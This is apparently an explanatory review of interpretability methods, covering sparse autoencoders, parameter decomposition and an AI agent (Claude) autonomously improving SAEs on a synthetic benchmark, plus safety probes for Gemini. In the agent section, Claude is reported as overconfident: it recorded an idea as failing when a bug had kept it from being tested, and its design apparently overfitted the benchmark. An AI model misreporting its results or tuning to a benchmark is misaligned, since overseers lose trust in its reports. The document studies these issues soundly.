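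The fairest control for a search over 100 losses is to train 100 times with the old loss, each time with a different seed and settings, and again report the best result. This can double the compute required. Ordinary tuning can be surprisingly effective. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of searches on mathematical problems and let a standard optimizer adjust only their numerical constants, with 24 evaluations each. In 13 of 15 cases, the result matched or beat the best program from the entire search. Without such a control, researchers can credit a new structure for a gain that came mostly from better constants.

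Of the remedies, only staged evaluation saves computation. In RLDiscover it cut the computation for a search to about a fifteenth, but it risks discarding candidates that improve slowly at first. For the AIME scaffolds, Gideoni and colleagues calculate that reducing the standard deviation to half a point would require more than 60 passes per question, over 20 times the usual computation. Giving extra passes only to the top 20% of scaffolds takes about half as much computation as giving them to all. With this procedure and a selection rule that compares whole distributions of scores instead of averages, independent sampling found a scaffold that held up on the 2025 questions. That scaffold did about as well as a majority vote over ten answers.

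## What a method for decomposing a network consists of

In the searches described so far, the template determined what a candidate could be. A search for ways to decompose a trained network also needs a template, but this one is harder to design because researchers disagree about what the parts of a network are.

### Why neurons make poor units

A neuron is one number in a network's vector of activations. Many neurons are polysemantic, which means that they respond to several unrelated things rather than one recognizable thing, so a list of neurons is not a good decomposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues traced this to superposition, in which a network stores more features (properties of its input) than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions.

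Their toy model squeezes a list x of feature amounts into a shorter vector h and tries to recover it:

h = Wx, y = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Take three features, two neurons and b = 0, and let the columns of W point 120° apart: w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

| Features present | h | Wᵀh | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
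| 2 | (−0.5, 0.87) | (−0.5, 1, −0.5) | (0, 1, 0) |
| 3 | (−0.5, −0.87) | (−0.5, −0.5, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

The network recovers any single feature perfectly, because ReLU removes the interference of −0.5. When two features are active together, the network outputs each at half strength, and when all three are active, they cancel. The three directions are the natural units here, since the individual neurons are hard to interpret: the first has the value −0.5 for both feature 2 and feature 3, and the second is zero for both feature 1 and an empty input.

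Superposition is worthwhile only if features are rare. If each feature is present with probability p, independently of the others, this arrangement has an average squared error of 1.5p² + 1.5p³. The alternative is to give features 1 and 2 a neuron each and always guess p for feature 3. Its error is p(1 − p). Superposition has the lower error when p is below 1/3. At p = 0.1, its error is 0.017, compared with 0.09 for the alternative.

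*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) explains that a network representing more features than it has dimensions must give them overlapping directions, but may still leave other features out. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition and polysemantic neurons to carry over to real networks. They were much less sure that the geometry would, so the 120° angles may not appear in real networks.

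### Dictionary learning and the sparse autoencoder

If directions are the units, the task is to find them from activations alone. From here on, x stands for a vector of activations, the h of the toy model. Dictionary learning writes it as

x ≈ Dz + b, with z sparse

The columns of D are the directions, and there are usually many more of them than x has dimensions. The vector z holds the amount of each direction, and sparse means that most of these amounts are zero. Leaving b aside, the standard problem is to choose D and a z ≥ 0 for every x so as to minimize

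Σ ‖x − Dz‖² + λR(z)

R(z) penalizes the code z for being large or having many active entries. The usual choice is the L1 norm, the sum of the entries' absolute values. The columns of D must have length at most one, because making D large and z tiny would otherwise avoid the penalty. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace the approach to 1990s research on sparse coding.

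Finding the best z for each x takes an iterative calculation. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces it with a single network layer:

z = g(Wᵀx + b_e), x̂ = Dz + b_d

In the original design, g is ReLU and training minimizes ‖x − x̂‖² + λΣzᵢ. The entries of z are called latents.

This shortcut can give the wrong values when features occur together. On the toy network's activations, an SAE whose W and D both hold the three true directions correctly identifies any feature that occurs alone. When features 1 and 2 are both present, its encoder returns (0.5, 0.5, 0), although z = (1, 1, 0) would reproduce x exactly. Different encoder weights would not fix this. For latent 1 to keep the same value when feature 2 or 3 is added, its encoder direction would have to be perpendicular to both w₂ and w₃, and the plane has no such direction.

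The L1 penalty causes a second error, called shrinkage. If the true amount of a direction is a, the SAE's estimate z minimizes (a − z)² + λz, which gives z = a − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, every estimate is 0.1 too low.

### Five choices

Whatever its details, a decomposition method has to settle five things:

- which object it takes apart, such as the activations at one layer or the weights;
- what a part is, such as a direction;
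- how the parts combine to give back the whole;
- what counts as simple;
- what the decomposition must preserve.

The original SAE decomposes the activations at one place in the network. The parts are directions, which the SAE multiplies by non-negative coefficients and adds together. A set of coefficients is simple if its total is small, and the weighted sum of directions has to reconstruct the activation vector.

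Most later SAE designs change only the measure of simplicity and the function g that enforces it. A gated SAE computes separately whether a latent is on and how large it is, and penalizes only the on-or-off part, which reduces shrinkage. A JumpReLU SAE keeps a value unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold θ and otherwise sets it to zero. Its penalty is the number of active latents, which has no useful gradient, so training uses an approximate one. A TopK SAE has no penalty and keeps the k largest values for each input. A BatchTopK SAE keeps the largest values across a whole batch, k per input on average, so complicated inputs can use more latents than simple ones.

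To see the differences, suppose that Wᵀx + b_e is (0.9, 0.5, 0.1, −0.2) for input A and (0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0) for input B.

| Design | z for input A | z for input B |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | (0.9, 0.5, 0.1, 0) | (0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0) |
| JumpReLU, θ = 0.3 | (0.9, 0.5, 0, 0) | (0.4, 0, 0, 0) |
| TopK, k = 1 | (0.9, 0, 0, 0) | (0.4, 0, 0, 0) |
| BatchTopK, k = 1 | (0.9, 0.5, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) |

A Matryoshka SAE changes what the method must preserve by requiring each of several nested groups of latents, from the first few up to the full dictionary, to reconstruct x by itself. This pushes the early latents toward general features and leaves specific ones to later latents. The aim is to limit feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one broad latent with several narrow ones.

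A matching-pursuit SAE replaces the one-layer encoder with a loop. At each step, it picks the direction that best matches what is left of x and subtracts that direction's contribution. On the activation for features 1 and 2, it first assigns 0.5 to w₁ and then 0.75 to w₂, then raises these amounts to 0.875 and 0.94, approaching the correct (1, 1, 0). The number of steps limits how many latents can be active, much as k does in TopK. The parts and the way they combine are the same as before, and the main improvement is that the method solves the same dictionary-learning problem better.

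### What each encoder assumes

These designs often reach similar accuracy at similar sparsity, but *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that the choice of g determines which concepts an SAE can find. It shows that ReLU and TopK encoders compute Wᵀx + b_e and then replace the result with the nearest point in an allowed set. The set for ReLU contains all vectors without negative entries, and the set for TopK contains only those of them with at most k entries above zero. JumpReLU combines ReLU with a similar step onto a set of zeros and ones. The allowed set shapes the region of activation space in which a latent is active, and a latent can specialize in a concept only if that region matches where the concept lies.

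| Design | Region where a latent is active | Assumption about concepts | Handles curved boundaries | Handles concepts of different dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | everything on one side of a flat boundary | a flat boundary separates each concept from the rest | no | yes |
| TopK | a union of pyramid-shaped regions | concepts differ in angle and have the same dimension | to some extent | no |

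Suppose two concepts lie along one direction, one at magnitude 1 and the other at magnitude 3, and zero means neither is present. A ReLU latent that is active at 1 but not at 0 is also active at 3, so no latent can represent the weaker concept alone. TopK does not help either, because the concepts have the same angle. Hindupur and colleagues cite evidence that some networks use magnitude this way. The dimension of a concept also matters for TopK, because TopK activates a fixed number of latents, k, on every input. Language models appear to arrange the days of the week in a circle, which needs two dimensions, while truth seems to need only one. If k is set to 2 to fit the days of the week, an input that involves only truth activates one latent too many.

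Hindupur and colleagues tested these predictions on synthetic data and on activations from real models, and found that SAEs systematically missed concepts that violated the SAEs' assumptions. They then designed an encoder, SpaDE, that allows for concepts with curved boundaries and concepts that differ in dimension, and it identified concepts that the others had missed. They don't present SpaDE as a universal solution, since the best encoder depends on how a model arranges its concepts, which nobody fully understands.

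All these encoders assume that a concept is a direction. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes an alternative in which concepts are points, and the reconstruction is a weighted average of a few landmark points, with weights that add up to one. For example, seven landmarks around the circle of weekdays would trace its outline. This is a larger change than a new g because it changes both what a part is and how parts combine.

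### Transcoders and crosscoders

A transcoder has the same form as an SAE, but it takes the activations that enter a layer and reconstructs the ones that leave it. It must therefore preserve what the layer does, and each latent has one direction for reading the input and another for writing the output. In a cross-layer transcoder, latents write to several layers. A crosscoder takes the activations of several layers together as its object and reconstructs them all, which helps when a network spreads one feature over many layers. An end-to-end SAE has the same object and parts as an ordinary SAE, but it is judged by the network's final output when the reconstruction replaces the original activations.

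Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, doubt that any of these methods leads to a short description of what a network computes. Latents may be sparse while the connections between them are dense, and a larger dictionary has more connections to explain. If a layer only multiplies its input by a matrix, a transcoder can still describe that single operation with ever more latents, each for a narrower kind of input. A dictionary also leaves relationships between its directions unexplained. For instance, one SAE's latent for Einstein pointed in a similar direction to its latents for physics, German topics and famous people. Braun and colleagues suspect that this similarity arises because the network applies the same physics-related operations to all physics-related activations, and they propose looking for those operations in the weights.

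### Writing the weights as a sum

Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), gives a different answer to every one of the five questions.

| Choice | Original SAE | Transcoder | APD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | activations at one place | a layer's input and output activations | the network's weights |
| Part | a direction | a direction to read and one to write | a set of weights as large as the network |
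| Combination | a sum with different amounts for each input | the same | one fixed sum, of which each input needs a few terms |
| Simplicity | small amounts | small amounts or few active latents | few components in use, each of low rank |
| Preserved | the activations | the layer's output | the weights and the network's output |

Let θ* be all the weights of the trained network and P₁, …, P_C the components. APD trains the components with three losses. One of them, the faithfulness loss, is the mean squared difference between θ* and the sum of the components.

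The minimality loss takes three steps for each input x:

1. Run the original network and use gradients to estimate how strongly each component influences the output. This estimate is the component's attribution.
2. Add up the k components with the largest attributions to get a reduced set of weights, κ(x).
3. Run the network with κ(x) and compute L_minimality = D(f(x; θ*), f(x; κ(x))), where f is the network's output and D measures the difference between two outputs.

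The simplicity loss relies on the rank of a matrix. A rank-one matrix u vᵀ reads one direction, v, and writes one direction, u. Any matrix is a sum of such pieces, with strengths called singular values, and its rank is the number of pieces it needs. APD penalizes

L_simplicity = Σ |λ|^p, with 0 < p < 1

where the sum runs over the singular values λ of all the components in use. With p = 0.5, one singular value of 1 costs 1, while two of 0.5 cost 1.41, so the loss favours fewer pieces.

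Each loss rules out a trivial solution that the other two would allow. A single component equal to the whole network is faithful and minimal but not simple. An arbitrary split into rank-one pieces is faithful and simple, but a single input may require all of the pieces. Without faithfulness, the components could belong to a different network that produces the same outputs.

Braun and colleagues tested APD on small networks whose correct decomposition they knew:

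- In the toy model of superposition, each column of W should become one component. With five features in two dimensions, the learned columns had an average cosine similarity of 0.998 with the true ones, where 1 means the same direction. With 40 features in ten dimensions, it was 0.996. The columns were too short, at 89% and 94% of the true length, which resembles shrinkage in SAEs.
- A second network used 50 neurons to compute x + ReLU(x) for 100 separate inputs. APD found a component for each of the 100 functions. Switching off half of the components changed the output little if the ones in use were spared, and a lot otherwise. Some components also did part of a second function.
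- A third network spread the same task over two layers of 25 neurons. APD again found components for the individual functions, including ones that spanned both layers, but more of them handled two functions at once.

Ordinary matrix factorization could not produce the first result, because the toy model needs five pieces and singular value decomposition can split a 2 × 5 matrix into at most two. But training was brittle in the two-dimensional case, and Braun and colleagues had to change how they computed attributions to get it to work. APD also needs a good value for k, which nobody would know for a real network. Each component takes as much memory as the whole network, so total memory could in the worst case grow with the square of the network's size.

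### Learning what can be removed

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced SPD, which changes the parts and the test of whether an input needs them. Its parts, called subcomponents, are rank-one pieces u vᵀ of a single weight matrix. For a 768 by 3,072 matrix, a full component takes about 2.4 million numbers and a subcomponent only 3,840. SPD can use more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, so it can still handle superposition.

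SPD also drops attributions and the fixed k. A small network predicts a causal importance g between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent on each input. Training then multiplies the subcomponent by a random mask

m = g + (1 − g)r, with r drawn evenly from 0 to 1

A subcomponent with g = 1 always stays at full strength. One with g = 0 may have any strength from nothing to full, and the network's output has to remain the same whatever strength it gets. The total loss is

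L = L_faithfulness + β₁L_random + β₂L_layerwise + β₃ Σ g^p

L_random is the change in the output when all the weight matrices have random masks. L_layerwise is the same quantity with masks in one matrix at a time, which makes training less noisy. The last term pushes every importance g toward zero, so a subcomponent keeps a high importance only if removing it changes the output.

Using SPD, Bushnaq and colleagues recovered the correct parts in all the toy models from the APD experiments, and in two harder ones that APD could not decompose reliably. *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition*, a summary from Goodfire, the interpretability company where the researchers now work, adds that the shrinkage no longer occurred. In one run on the toy model with five features, SPD started with 20 subcomponents, used five and reduced the rest to almost nothing, so the number of parts does not have to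 be known in advance. SPD is still fairly sensitive to its settings. It also finds only rank-one pieces of single matrices, which a separate clustering step has to group into larger components.

### One network, two kinds of part

The network with three features in two dimensions shows how the two families differ. An SAE trained on the network's hidden activations should find the three directions w₁, w₂ and w₃. A parameter decomposition of W should find three matrices, each with one column of W and zeros elsewhere. The matrices correspond one to one with the directions, but each matrix also specifies which input it acts on.

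An identity matrix I, which passes its input on unchanged, can be inserted between W and Wᵀ, as in one of the harder toy models for SPD. An SAE finds the same three directions before and after I. A transcoder across I can have three latents, and each feature on its own activates one of them.

Three rank-one pieces, one per feature, add up to the identity matrix: I = ⅔(w₁w₁ᵀ + w₂w₂ᵀ + w₃w₃ᵀ). But when only feature 1 is present, its piece produces two thirds of w₁ and the other two pieces supply the remaining third. Since none of the three can be removed, this split is worse than two pieces at right angles. SPD should find two subcomponents here, and clustering should join them into one component that passes on the whole input. Goodfire reports the corresponding result for the larger toy model, where SPD found one subcomponent per input feature and only as many more as the identity matrix required.

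The transcoder's parts represent properties of the input, whereas the parameter component represents a step in the computation. The transcoder also gives the wrong output for some inputs. When features 1 and 2 are both present, the identity matrix outputs (0.5, 0.87), but a transcoder with the three directions outputs half of that. The transcoder replaces the matrix with a different type of function, one that includes a ReLU, so it can be wrong on combinations of features that were rare in its training data.

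### A language model taken apart

In May 2026, Goodfire published *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues), which introduced adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), a successor to SPD that adds two losses. One keeps the random masks but adds masks that an adversary chooses by gradient ascent to do as much damage as possible. Random masks rarely produce the worst combination of ablations, so a decomposition can pass SPD's test while some supposedly unimportant subcomponents still matter.

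The test is this strict to rule out a trivial solution. A method could create a separate component for every training example, make it reproduce the right output and mark it as important on that example alone. With all the other components off, the reconstruction would be perfect, but the components would be a lookup table unrelated to how the network works. This solution fails when the other components may be partly on, because they interfere with the output.

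The other new loss penalizes subcomponents that are important often. For each subcomponent, it is proportional to

n · log₂(1 + n)

where n is the sum of g^p over all positions in the batch. Suppose that one rank-one piece serves two unrelated purposes, each at three positions, with g = 1. It then costs 6 · log₂7 = 16.8. Two separate pieces cost 2 · 3 · log₂4 = 12, so the loss favours splitting them, while the older penalty on g would be 6 in both cases.

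Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, trained on part of the Pile, a large text collection. They decomposed all 24 weight matrices in its attention and feed-forward layers. Of the 38,912 subcomponents they allowed, 9,972 remained in use, and an average of 205 were important at each position in a text. The table shows how well the subcomponents predict text under different masks. Compute recovered is the share of its original training that the model needed to reach the same loss.

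| Masks | Loss | Compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents on | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with g above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only subcomponents with g above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

A model that uses only the important subcomponents performs like one stopped at about a tenth of its training, even though the losses look close together. Bushnaq and colleagues compare this with a TopK SAE for GPT-4, which recovered 10% of the training compute when it replaced the activations of just one layer. The comparison is loose because the two original models may have differed in how efficiently they used their training compute.

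The researchers also trained transcoders on the same model. When each method used its standard objective, VPD lost less accuracy than the transcoders for a given number of active parts, under three ways of counting them. This test favors VPD because VPD trains on the network's output, while standard transcoders train on one layer's activations at a time. With matched objectives, VPD no longer always did better, though the transcoders did worse than VPD on objectives they had not trained on. A language model judged VPD's subcomponents about as coherent as the latents of standard transcoders, once the researchers ignored importances below 0.1.

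The evidence on feature splitting is stronger. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents eightfold, the number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000. The number of transcoder latents in use grew almost in proportion to dictionary size. VPD also works on attention layers, which have been difficult for activation-based methods, and most of its subcomponents there span several attention heads.

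In one case study, a small set of subcomponents passed a weaker test but failed an adversarial one. Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. With only six subcomponents, the probability rose to 0.895. These six were easy to interpret, with one path carrying the information that the princess is female and another detecting a verb and favouring a pronoun. But with adversarial masks on all the other subcomponents, the probability fell below 0.0005. A search that included the adversary kept 150 subcomponents, and these gave only 0.443 under attack. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that much earlier work on finding small circuits in networks has the same weakness.

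Bushnaq and colleagues also edited the model by hand, changing what one subcomponent writes so that the model would complete emoticons with a surprised face. The edit worked, but conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples did the same with fewer side effects. They acknowledge picking a favourable task.

The decomposition is not yet very robust. An adversary with 20 optimization steps produced a KL divergence of 0.83 from the original model's output. The divergence rose to 25 with 160 steps and 40 with 320, compared with 67 when every weight matrix is set to zero. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness is desirable, because an adversary can exploit tiny amounts of interference that hardly ever matter, but they can't say how much robustness is enough.

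The method has other limits. The graphs that Bushnaq and colleagues draw show how strongly one subcomponent influences another on a given text, but nobody could compute the model's output from them. The clustering step looks only at subcomponents that are important at the same position in a text, so it can miss mechanisms that connect different positions. The model is also tiny by current standards. Finally, Bushnaq and colleagues have no general measure of how simple a computation is, so for now they treat low rank and infrequent use as signs of simplicity. They know of at least one way in which rank alone gives the wrong answer.

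## Language models set to improve interpretability tools

In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, David Chanin (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, a benchmark with known right answers and told it to raise the score. Running as a coding agent for about two days, the model redesigned the sparse autoencoder and raised the score substantially. It is much less clear whether the new design works better on real language models.

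### A synthetic model with known features

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so nobody can check directly whether an SAE has found them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, get around this by generating activations from features that they choose themselves. Their standard model has 16,384 features, each of them a direction in a space of 768 dimensions. It produces an activation vector in four steps:

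1. Draw a random number for every feature, with slight correlations between features, and turn on the features whose numbers exceed a threshold. The thresholds make the commonest feature active about 40% of the time and the rarest about 0.05%.
2. Apply a hierarchy. Two thirds of the features form 128 trees, in which every parent has four children. A child stays on only if its parent is on, and at most one of the four siblings can be on.
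3. Give each active feature an amount, typically between 4 and 5. A child's amount also rises and falls with its parent's.
4. Multiply each direction by its amount and add everything up, along with a constant vector.

On average, 34 features are active at once, and a typical feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its closest neighbour.

An SAE trains only on the activation vectors. It has 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of features, to match real language models, which probably have more features than any SAE has latents. Training takes about 20 minutes on one processor, which makes the benchmark convenient for an automated search.

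Two measures compare the trained SAE with the ground truth. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each latent with a different feature to get the best overall match, then averages the absolute cosine similarities of the pairs. An MCC of 1 would mean every latent points exactly along a feature.

F1 measures whether latents are active at the right times. It pairs each latent with the feature closest in direction and computes

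F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Precision, P, is the share of the latent's activations on which the feature is present. Recall, R, is the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent is active. If a feature occurs 1,000 times, its latent is active 1,000 times, and the two coincide 880 times, then P, R and F1 are all 0.88. The benchmark averages F1 over all latents.

The best design that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested, a Matryoshka SAE, reached an F1 of about 0.88 and an MCC of 0.78. For comparison, they trained a logistic-regression probe, a small classifier that reads activations, for each feature. The probes reached a mean F1 of 0.974, but they were trained on the correct labels, which an SAE never gets.

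### Two days of research sprints

Chanin ran Claude in a loop of "research sprints". In each sprint, Claude proposed an idea, wrote the code, trained an SAE and wrote a report. Chanin occasionally edited the list of ideas in the task file while the loop ran. F1 reached 0.95 by the first morning and 0.97 within another day, and MCC rose to 0.84. An F1 of 0.97 would mean 30 missed occurrences instead of 120 in the example above.

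Five changes went into the final design.

| Change | What it does | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Falling k | Training starts with more active latents per input and steadily reduces the number to the target | An option in Chanin's code that Claude tried unprompted |
| Detached levels | The intermediate nested groups no longer adjust the latents of smaller groups, though the full dictionary still does | An option in Chanin's code that he had also suggested |
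| LISTA encoder | The encoder corrects its first answer once | A 2010 paper that Claude found |
| TERM loss | Badly reconstructed activations count for more | A paper on SAEs for rare concepts that Claude found |
| Sorting by frequency | Latents move between the nested groups according to how often they are active | Chanin's idea |

Chanin credits the LISTA encoder with a few percentage points and describes the benefit of TERM as very minor. He gives no separate figures for the other three changes, so it is unclear how much of the nine-point gain came from Claude's own ideas. The falling k also has precedents. Anthropic recommends something similar for JumpReLU SAEs, and a commenter on Chanin's post noted that Llama Scope had already used it.

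TERM replaces the average loss with

(1/t) · log( average of e^(tℓ) )

where ℓ is the loss on one activation and t sets how strongly the formula favours large losses. Claude used t ≈ 0.002. An activation whose loss is 100 higher than another's then counts e^0.2 = 1.22 times as much in training. The paper that Claude took this from used it to capture rare concepts and did not propose it as a general improvement to SAEs.

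Sorting by frequency moves a latent forward in a Matryoshka SAE's dictionary if it learns a common feature. Without sorting, each latent's position is fixed, and the early positions have to hold common features. If a late latent learns a common feature, training then has to undo this and make an early latent learn it instead.

### One step of LISTA by hand

*Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding* (2010) starts from an older algorithm called ISTA. ISTA finds a sparse code by repeatedly reconstructing the input from the current code, measuring the error, shifting the code to reduce the error, and setting small entries to zero. This can take many rounds. The paper's version, LISTA, learns the matrices used in each round, so it needs only a few rounds.

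Claude's version adds a single round to a BatchTopK encoder:

p = Wᵀ(x − b_d) + b_e, z = BatchTopK(p)

r = x − b_d − Dz

p′ = p + 0.3 · Wᵀr, z′ = BatchTopK(p′)

The first line is the ordinary encoder. The second computes r, the part of the input that the first code fails to reproduce. The third adds a fraction of this error back to the scores and selects the latents again.

Suppose three latents have directions d₁ = (1, 0, 0), d₂ = (0, 1, 0) and d₃ = (0.8, 0, 0.6), W equals D, the biases are zero and two latents are kept per input. The input contains feature 1 with strength 1 and feature 2 with strength 0.7, so x = (1, 0.7, 0).

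| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True amount | 1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| First scores, p | 1 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| First code, z | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Correction, 0.3 · Wᵀr | −0.19 | 0.21 | −0.24 |
| New scores, p′ | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.56 |
| New code, z′ | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0 |

Feature 3 is absent, but its direction overlaps so much with feature 1's that latent 3 scores higher than latent 2 in the first selection. The first code therefore contains too much of direction 1 and none of direction 2, and r = (−0.64, 0.7, −0.48). The correction lowers the scores of latents 1 and 3 and raises the score of latent 2, so the second selection is right. The squared error falls from 1.13 to 0.08. The activation amounts are still wrong, but this doesn't affect F1, which depends only on which latents are active.

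The decoder and the kind of part it uses are the same as in any other SAE. The round also helps explain how an SAE could match the probes. A probe detects its feature from one weighted sum of the activation, whereas the corrected encoder can adjust for what the other active latents already explain.

Chanin had not heard of LISTA, though he thinks an expert in both SAEs and classical dictionary learning would find the combination obvious. A commenter confirmed that SAE researchers were familiar with such algorithms in 2024. The commenter's group had suggested that its dictionary-learning algorithm could replace an SAE's encoder after training, and had separately used FISTA, a faster relative of ISTA.

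In follow-up experiments, Chanin and Claude tried more than three rounds, a learned step size in place of 0.3, and separate weights for each round. These versions reconstructed the activations better but tracked the true features less well. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had seen the same pattern in matching-pursuit SAEs, which also correct their code step by step, when they squeezed the features into fewer dimensions. A flexible encoder can apparently use chance overlaps between directions to reduce reconstruction error.

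A bug may be a simpler explanation for why additional LISTA rounds did not help. Chanin's published code is correct for one round, but in the second round it subtracts the new reconstruction from the old error instead of from the input. In the example, a correct second round would move latent 1 from 0.81 to 0.87, closer to its true value of 1, but the published code moves it to 0.37. Chanin labels the code as pseudocode, so the real program may differ. If it doesn't, the experiments with several rounds did not properly test LISTA.

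### A second agent, a different answer

A commenter reported running a group of Claude agents on the same benchmark two weeks earlier and reaching an F1 of 0.989. Their method works on an SAE after training. It gives each active latent i a score

s_i = dᵢ · r + zᵢ‖dᵢ‖²

and switches the latent off if the score is below a threshold. The score measures how much of direction dᵢ would be missing from the reconstruction if latent i were off. For the first code in the example, latent 1 scores −0.64 + 1 = 0.36 and latent 3 scores −0.8 + 0.8 = 0. Latent 3 contributes nothing that the rest of the code lacks, so the method removes it.

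The method removed about a third of the active latents. It can only switch latents off, so it raises precision but cannot recover latent 2, which was missing from the first code. It should therefore work best on an SAE that activates too many latents.

The SAE's average F1 of 0.989 is higher than the probes' 0.974, so the probes were not a true upper limit. The two averages also cover slightly different sets of features, since the probes' average is over the 4,096 most frequent features and the SAE's is over whichever features its latents match.

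MCC has a firmer limit. Chanin trained a decoder with 4,096 directions on the true feature activations, as if the encoder were perfect, and its MCC was about 0.87. With too few latents, each direction shifts toward features that have no latent, because this lowers the reconstruction error. Claude's design closed two thirds of the gap between 0.78 and 0.87. Chanin doubts that an SAE of this width can exceed 0.87 without something like a new reconstruction loss.

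### Where the agent needed supervision

Claude was often too confident about its results. In one sprint, it reported that an idea did not work when a bug had kept the code from testing it. Claude found the bug and repeated the sprint only after Chanin told it to check whether the code was running. Otherwise, the loop would have recorded a false negative and might never have returned to the idea.

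Claude also kept building on the first changes that worked. It could see its earlier reports, and Chanin had to push it to try something different. He suggests hiding the reports or generating ideas in a separate session. He compares the agent to a fast and very capable master's student who needs some guidance.

Lange, Grillotti and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Scientist*, build safeguards of this kind into a general research system. One agent, which cannot run experiments, writes a hypothesis, a plan and a checklist. A second agent carries out the plan, and an attempt counts as complete only if it passes every item on the checklist. A bug like the one in Chanin's experiment would be more likely to be found in this system. The system can also clear the agents' histories at intervals, while keeping the best program, so that old results do not bias new ideas. Its final evaluation uses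 different data from the search. The highlighted case studies cover language-model adaptation, evolutionary optimizers, reinforcement learning and training without backpropagation, so they do not show how well these safeguards would work for SAEs.

### From synthetic data to a language model

Random seeds are unlikely to explain Claude's gain, because the scores in *SynthSAEBench* vary so little across five seeds that the spread is invisible on most of the plots. The larger risk is that the design suits only one synthetic model. Claude optimized the design and reported its scores on the same 16,384 features and hierarchy, and Chanin suspects that it overfitted the design to them. The search behind VAD-CFR overfitted in the same way. Chanin planned to test the changes on a set of synthetic models with different properties.

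Chanin's first tests on real language models were inconclusive. The LISTA encoder seemed to break with a step of 0.3, and with smaller steps he could not tell its effect from noise. He doesn't identify the cause, but the step may be too large when many active latents have similar directions. If 100 active latents all had cosine similarities of 0.1 with one another, the errors along their shared direction would add up, and a step of 0.3 would overshoot the correct value by more than twice the original error.

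He thinks sorting by frequency is almost certainly an improvement but has not proved it. SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs on language models, requires several seeds and sparsity levels, and he estimates that properly testing one change can easily cost over $1,000. The tests also gave contradictory results. Typically, scores rose on targeted probe perturbation (TPP) but fell on spurious correlation removal (SCR). Both tests remove selected latents and measure the effect on classifiers.

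Chanin later examined SAEBench in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026). He trained four Matryoshka SAEs that differed only in their number of nested levels, with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 metrics showed differences between the designs that were clearly larger than chance variation, and four of those seven measure reconstruction. On several others, including some versions of TPP and SCR, the best design was different for each seed. In some settings, both scores fell during training. A rise in TPP with a fall in SCR is therefore very weak evidence for or against a design, and most SAEBench metrics could fail to detect a real improvement as small as the ones Claude may have found.

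One commenter on the original post worried that agents would increasingly optimize benchmark scores directly, and that much of the reported progress would be noise. The commenter had worked on a search for activation probes, where a separate test set showed how much of the progress was real. Chanin agreed that the concern probably applied to part of his own study, but he still thinks such runs are worthwhile if even one in ten produces a real insight.

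### A search for better probes

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read the internal activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Google's language model, while it processes a prompt. The model computes these activations anyway, so running a probe takes far less computation than having a second language model read the prompt. A probe does not decompose a network, because researchers decide in advance what it should detect and supply labelled examples.

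The difficulty was that a prompt can run to a million tokens (words or pieces of words), while training on such prompts is very expensive. An attention probe computes a value v_j and a relevance score a_j for each token j and returns the weighted average

Σ e^(a_j) v_j / Σ e^(a_j)

Suppose one incriminating token has a relevance of 5 and all the others have 0. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the incriminating one gets 60% of the weight. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, it gets 0.02%, and the probe misses the attack. Kramár and colleagues hand-designed an alternative, MultiMax, which takes the highest value instead of an average. Length no longer dilutes the signal, but a long harmless prompt has more chances to contain one suspicious token.

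Kramár and colleagues also gave a plain attention probe to AlphaEvolve, which wrote and tested about 2,500 variations. The search score was a weighted error on validation prompts, excluding jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) and harmless long prompts. They compared two of the winning programs, one from early in the search and one from the end, with other probes on separate test prompts. For each type of probe, they trained 100 seeds and used the one with the lowest validation error. The last column of the table is a weighted average over nine kinds of prompt.

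| Classifier | Long attacks missed, % | Harmless long prompts flagged, % | Known jailbreaks missed, % | Test error, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 99.1 | 0.5 | 70.5 | 6.18 |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4 | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.35 |
| Attention probe, the starting point | 87.9 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 3.53 |
| AlphaEvolve, early | 7.8 | 1.1 | 42.3 | 2.87 |
| Rolling attention probe | 3.0 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 2.64 |
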